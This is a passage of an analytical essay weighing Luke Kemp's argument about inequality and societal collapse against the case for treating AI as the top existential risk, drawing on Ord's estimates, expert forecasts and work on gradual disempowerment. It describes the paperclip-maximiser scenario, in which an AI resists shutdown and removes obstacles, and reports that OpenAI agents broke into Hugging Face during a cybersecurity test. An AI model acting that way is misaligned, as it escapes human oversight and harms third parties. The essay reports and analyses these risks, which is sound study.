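The figures on inequality raise another problem. Kemp puts late Roman inequality at about three quarters of the theoretical maximum, at which one person would take the whole surplus, but he also mentions a study that found about the same average level across past societies. If most of them were as unequal as Rome, we can't use the level of inequality to identify which ones were about to fall. Kemp's argument therefore has to rest on inequality rising within each society before its collapse. *Goliath's Curse* has timelines that show this for places from Çatalhöyük in modern Turkey to Tiwanaku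 in South America. To test the idea properly, we would also need to know how often inequality rose without a collapse following.

Past collapses are even weaker evidence about extinction, since humanity survived all of them. Some people hardly noticed. When the western Roman Empire fell, a peasant in Spain might have found only that the tax collector spoke a different language. Skeletons suggest that people in the former empire grew taller and healthier, although, as Hagens pointed out on the podcast, that leaves out those who died in the collapse. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues themselves urge care in drawing lessons from premodern societies.

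The fear that a collapse today could end in extinction depends on things Rome never had, such as nuclear weapons and billions of people who rely on industrial farming. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe one possible route to extinction. If industrial farming failed, the survivors might live in small, scattered groups, with most of the easily reached fossil fuels already used up, and their numbers might fall too low for them to cooperate effectively. They call reasoning about such a world speculative, and extinction "a high bar". History provides stronger evidence that inequality can make a disaster worse than that it can make a disaster end in extinction.

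### AI and the silicon Goliath

Kemp treats AI as a product of what *Goliath's Curse* calls Goliath traps, situations such as arms races in which everyone pursues their own advantage and ends up worse off. Kemp thinks ordinary people are quite good at avoiding such traps. In laboratory games about a shared resource, for example, players usually avoid ruining it once they can talk to each other. States and large companies fall into these traps much more often. On The Great Simplification, Kemp asked listeners to imagine ExxonMobil or the United States as a person, and described someone boastful, suspicious of the neighbours and constantly stockpiling weapons. As long as such organisations compete for power, Kemp expects them to keep inventing worse weapons and eventually to use them.

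This is why Kemp doesn't want to study AI in isolation. If nobody deals with the races, the world will still face the next dangerous technology after making one safe. But the comparison with a nasty person can mislead, because a race can continue even if everyone in it is decent and would like to stop. The head of an AI company may want to slow down but fear that a less careful rival will take the lead. The difference matters because better leaders would help if the problem is bad character, but would help much less if it is competitive pressure.

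Kemp sees three possible futures. In the first, self-termination, the races continue until they end in nuclear war or something worse.

The second requires considerable luck. Countries cut their emissions, nobody uses nuclear weapons, and researchers find ways to align dangerous AI systems. People survive and may even live in abundance, but under what Kemp calls a "silicon Goliath", a society in which a small elite uses AI to understand and control everyone else. The three conditions that produced the first Goliaths return in new forms.

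| Condition | Early states | Silicon Goliath |
|---|---|---|
| Resources that are easy to see, steal and store | Grain | Data, as well as grain and fossil fuels |
| Weapons that a few people can monopolise | Bronze swords and axes | Nuclear weapons and killer robots |
| Land that is hard to leave | River valleys hemmed in by desert or sea | Mass surveillance |

In the third future, people break up these concentrations of power and build democratic global institutions. Kemp thinks this is the least likely of the three and the one most worth fighting for. He gives no probabilities, but thinks mass surveillance states are close to the default in the short term, even if collapse follows later.

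Kemp's worry about the silicon Goliath differs from the fear that AI will escape human control, because the danger in this future comes from AI doing what its owners want. Researchers could solve alignment completely and still make this future more likely. The idea still has something in common with the tradition Kemp criticises. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a silicon Goliath that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify. Kemp and Ord both fear this outcome, though Kemp sees it as the likely result of trends that are thousands of years old.

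### Citizens' juries

Kemp's remedy is to spread power more evenly. Unions could bargain with technology companies over the price of people's data. More open borders and less surveillance would make it easier to leave, and less military secrecy would let voters monitor weapons. For political decisions, Kemp proposes citizens' assemblies and juries, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and deliberate.

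Kemp gives two examples of what juries might have changed. In the 1980s, a jury with authority over Exxon would almost certainly have refused to let the company bury its own research on climate change. In 1945, a jury of plumbers, nurses and farmers would have decided whether to allow the first atomic test. According to Kemp, scientists couldn't then rule out that the test would set fire to the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Germany had already been defeated, and Kemp is sure that the jury would have said no. This second example is less convincing than the first, because the United States was still at war with Japan, and jurors who heard from physicists that the danger was remote and from generals that the bomb would save American lives might well have said yes.

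Cremer and Kemp had already made a more general case for putting policies on existential risk before citizens. They gave three reasons. First, the people who would bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. Second, diverse groups can reach better answers than groups of similar experts, according to models by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page. Third, ordinary people are often more cautious than their governments. Surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons, for example. The third reason is the most relevant to AI, but it assumes that the public will stay cautious when a dangerous technology also offers large benefits.

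Hagens objected that juries work on a small scale, while the hierarchies Kemp wants to restrain are global. Kemp saw no reason why juries couldn't work on a larger scale. Countries already elect small groups to represent millions of people, and could choose them by lot instead, since elections tend to reward people who want status. Digital tools could let many more people join the deliberation. Kemp also argued that hardly anyone has tried to improve democracy, and guessed that governments spend at least a hundred times as much on their armed forces as on improving it.

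Citizens' juries are a good answer if the difficulty is the number of people involved. Like an opinion poll, a few hundred citizens can represent a large country about as well as a small one. But AI companies in different countries are racing each other, and no jury has authority over all of them. A jury in California could order one company to stop but not its competitor in China, and the company's lawyers would point this out to the jurors.

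## The case for putting AI first, and the evidence

The case for putting AI first is simpler than Kemp's. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, companies may build one within a decade or two, and very little else could wipe out eight billion people spread across every continent.

The claim that AI could do this rests largely on two ideas that Bostrom developed. Kasirzadeh (2024) explains both in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* before arguing that they leave something out. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a brilliant AI could have a trivial or terrible goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself and remove obstacles. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible works out that people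 might switch it off and that their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paper clips.

Unlike a virus or an eruption, such an AI could go after the survivors. But the two ideas show only that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, not that companies would build one with such goals or that nobody could stop it.

People can want to prevent this without being utilitarians. When Cremer posted the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who recommends grants described someone who has no interest in digital minds, wants eight billion ordinary people to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and values future generations at only 1% of the present one. The commenter thought such a person would, for many practical purposes, make the same decisions as someone who accepts all three pillars of the techno-utopian approach.

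The arithmetic partly supports this. If people live for 80 years, that future contains ten trillion people, who together count as much as 100 billion people today. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a billion lives. Cutting it by one in a million would be worth 100,000, far fewer than the ten billion that strong longtermists get from their low estimate. This more ordinary view therefore supports working on large risks but not gambling on tiny ones.

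The same commenter conceded some of Cremer and Kemp's points, including that the field should put less weight on technological determinism and that the line between direct and indirect risks is crude. Another commenter defended the field's unusual ethics as a division of labour, arguing that longtermists care more than most people about extinction, so everyone gains if they have more influence over that issue and less over others. Someone replied that this stops working when longtermists recommend something that affects everybody, such as mass surveillance.

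### Ord's estimates

The best-known ranking of hazards comes from Ord's *The Precipice*. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed four of the book's estimates and explained how the risks had changed.

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years | Change by 2024, according to Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
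| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |

These figures cover the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Ord gave no new ones because he had rounded the originals heavily and thought none had changed much. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are only meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Even so, his estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for climate change, so the figures would have to be badly wrong for climate change to be the greater risk.

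Ord thinks the risk from climate change has fallen because emissions are well below the RCP8.5 scenario and because the IPCC has narrowed its estimate of how much warming they will cause. The IPCC now estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C, with a 95% chance that the figure is below 5 °C. *Climate Endgame* gives an 18% chance of more than 4.5 °C, which is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's estimate. But both of Ord's points are about how hot the planet will get, and they leave open Kemp's question of what moderate warming would do to a country already at war or badly governed.

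Ord gives Kemp some support on nuclear war. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation had withdrawn its funding, which had made up about 45% of the total for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. Ord had kept his estimate of the risk low because nobody knows of a scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, but he now expects the arsenals to grow.

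Ord worried about the new AI race between the world's largest companies, but found some reassurance in language models. They weren't inherently agents pursuing their own goals, and he thought they might level off near human ability because they learn from human writing. Both reasons for reassurance have since weakened. Companies now run language models as agents, often many at once, and in a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord was impressed by an AI's disproof of a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He also said he was 50% confident that AI able to take over the world would arrive by 2038. He thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was unlikely but credible, and he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence.

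### Do interactions change the ranking?

Ord's list of hazards leaves out risk factors such as war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that such a war could push countries to use weapons of mass destruction or to invent worse ones. One way to measure a risk factor is by how much the total risk would fall without it.

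Indirect effects can account for most of the extinction risk from a hazard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose climate change has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction directly. Suppose it also raises the chance of nuclear war by five percentage points, and such a war has a 2% chance of causing extinction. The indirect risk is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%, which makes the total 0.11%, eleven times the direct figure.

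AI would still rank above climate change if it had a 1% chance of causing extinction, but it would rank below climate change if the chance were 0.1%. However, AI might also make war more likely, for example by setting off an arms race. If it raised the chance of nuclear war by the same five percentage points, AI would rank above climate change even at 0.1%.

| | Direct risk of extinction | Risk through nuclear war | Total |
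|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| AI, low estimate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| AI, high estimate | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

If nuclear war has a 2% chance of causing extinction, then even if climate change made such a war certain, it would add at most 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction this way. That is a fifth of the 10% risk Ord assigns to AI. Someone who accepts Ord's figure would need several other ways climate change could add substantially to extinction risk before ranking it above AI, while someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone could rank climate change first on the basis of just one.

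The example supports working on war more than working on climate change. The second column is 0.1% in every row, and preventing nuclear war would remove that 0.1% from all of them. War is also one of the subjects that Jehn and colleagues found neglected.

The result also depends on counting only extinction. Suppose, again using an invented number, that half of all nuclear wars would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Climate change would then add 2.5 percentage points to the risk of global catastrophe, 25 times what it adds to the risk of extinction. Kemp's causes therefore look much more important to someone who wants to prevent global catastrophe than to someone concerned only with extinction.

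### Is the danger from AI still speculative?

The case for putting AI first depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that. The largest survey covered 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Before the public event, a discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was around 50%, though people who attend a discussion of AI and extinction are not a random sample.

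Forecasters usually estimate the chance that a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, AI experts gave separate estimates for a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute also asked about this kind of catastrophe in a 2022 tournament, whose participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions.

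| Forecasters | Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% |

In 2022, the superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing such a catastrophe, about twice the chance they gave AI. The track records of the superforecasters and the experts give little reason to believe one group over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and accuracy over those few years is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

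The 2026 experts also estimated the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 30% of that risk to AI if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. The slow scenario therefore leaves most of the risk to other causes, as Kemp would expect. But AI's progress in mathematics and software since then has been much closer to the rapid scenario. The forecasters also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some treated the main alternatives to AI as separate risks, while others thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a disaster without it. Cremer and Kemp raised the same kind of overlap as an objection to sorting risks by hazard.

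Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, made headlines in September 2026 by putting the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reported that he did so after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

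Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support percentage estimates of extinction risk from AI, and that these estimates make a wild claim sound scientific. The objection about data is right, because there are no past human extinctions to count. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But a critic who rejects all such estimates can't then claim that the risk is small. Kemp's side has the same problem, because nobody has data on how often inequality leads to extinction either.

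The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), thinks that arguing about probabilities misses the point. He blames the framing of the debate, saying that the industry has set its terms, journalists assume that people who build AI must know best, and companies encourage the myth that only geniuses can understand their products. He also complains that companies present technical progress as close to a law of nature, the same determinism that Cremer and Kemp criticize.

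The warnings do not look like simple self-promotion, though Ball is right that building a technology doesn't make someone an expert on extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, left Google to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to find ways to control the pace of AI development. In any case, a company's motives aren't evidence of what its systems can do.

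Direct evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that two tests of hacking skill, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that leading AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Song warned that this could enable large-scale cyberattacks without suitable safeguards.

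AI agents can attack real software, and some have broken into another company's systems during a test. An AI trying to cause extinction would need much more than this, including a way to kill people who live far from any computer and the ability to carry on after governments noticed. Even Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that "most people could die" if humanity lost control of superintelligence, which is less than extinction.

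Cremer and Kemp's word "speculative" therefore fits the last part of the argument, from loss of control to extinction, much better than the first part, although it fitted both in 2021.

### Do warnings about AI crowd out other dangers?

Kemp's complaint about neglect assumes that attention to superintelligence draws attention away from other concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this assumption in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its current harms, or stressed its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers from AI.

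Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's other problems. But they did not test whether it reduces concern about climate change or war, which is closer to Kemp's complaint. They also studied how people feel after reading headlines, while much of the competition Kemp describes is over money. Money that a foundation spends on one risk is not available for another, even if people can worry about both, and the cuts at ALLFED came from a shortage of funding.

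### AI as a systemic risk

Some researchers reject the choice between AI and systemic risk because they think AI could cause a catastrophe by weakening society. Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the usual picture, in which a superintelligence destroys humanity in one abrupt event. The alternative, the "accumulative hypothesis", is that AI causes many smaller harms over a long period, each of which makes society less resilient, until a shock sets off an irreversible collapse.

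AI-made fakes could leave people unable to trust the news, while companies hand control of power grids and banks to systems that hardly anyone understands. A cyberattack that society would otherwise have survived might then cause it to collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases or nuclear weapons, in which each addition looks minor. In the terms of Kemp's model, these smaller harms increase vulnerability.

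Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made a related argument in 2022, before ChatGPT. They treated existing AI as a risk factor that could worsen known dangers such as nuclear war, even without superintelligence. Rivalry over AI could discourage countries from cooperating, lead developers to neglect safety, and raise the chance of armed conflict. Technology companies could grow too powerful for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could also help people deal with existential risks, but don't try to estimate the net effect.

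Both papers have the same weakness as Kemp's argument about inequality. It is easy to see how AI could make a society more fragile, but much harder to show that the resulting collapse would be permanent, let alone that it would kill everyone. The accumulative hypothesis describes a possible route but does not estimate how likely it is.

Work on "gradual disempowerment" tries to explain why the loss might be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the founding paper, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, on risks that come from "complex interactions between multiple societal systems", each moving away from human control. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a coauthor of the founding paper, explained the reasoning to Wiblin in August 2025. Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last few centuries because they needed workers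 and soldiers. If AI can do both jobs more cheaply, governments will have less reason to grant people freedom, and those that restrict it may gain an advantage. Culture could drift too, as machines increasingly communicate with each other. All of this could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked.

Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, the profits will go to people, who will be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that people would lose their share, only that they would be very vulnerable. He still put the chance of "doom", the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. That is a high figure given that he calls the mechanism fuzzy in places, but it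 also covers faster takeovers. The future he thinks most likely starts with gradual disempowerment and ends with AI that people have failed to align.

Other forecasters share part of the political worry. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression, which resemble the silicon Goliath that Kemp fears.

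If AI is partly a systemic risk, some measures would reduce both AI risk and systemic risk. Slowing the race between companies, for example, would give safety researchers more time and leave less power in a few hands. But other spending helps with only one danger, such as grain reserves for surviving a nuclear war or research on aligning a superintelligence. Duvenaud himself thinks that ordinary research on losing control of AI is still massively underfunded, although he considers how to keep a whole civilisation on humanity's side an even more neglected question.

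Duvenaud's argument is also a problem for Kemp's remedies, since a union has little to bargain with once machines can do its members' jobs. If Duvenaud is right, people would have to win more power before that happens.
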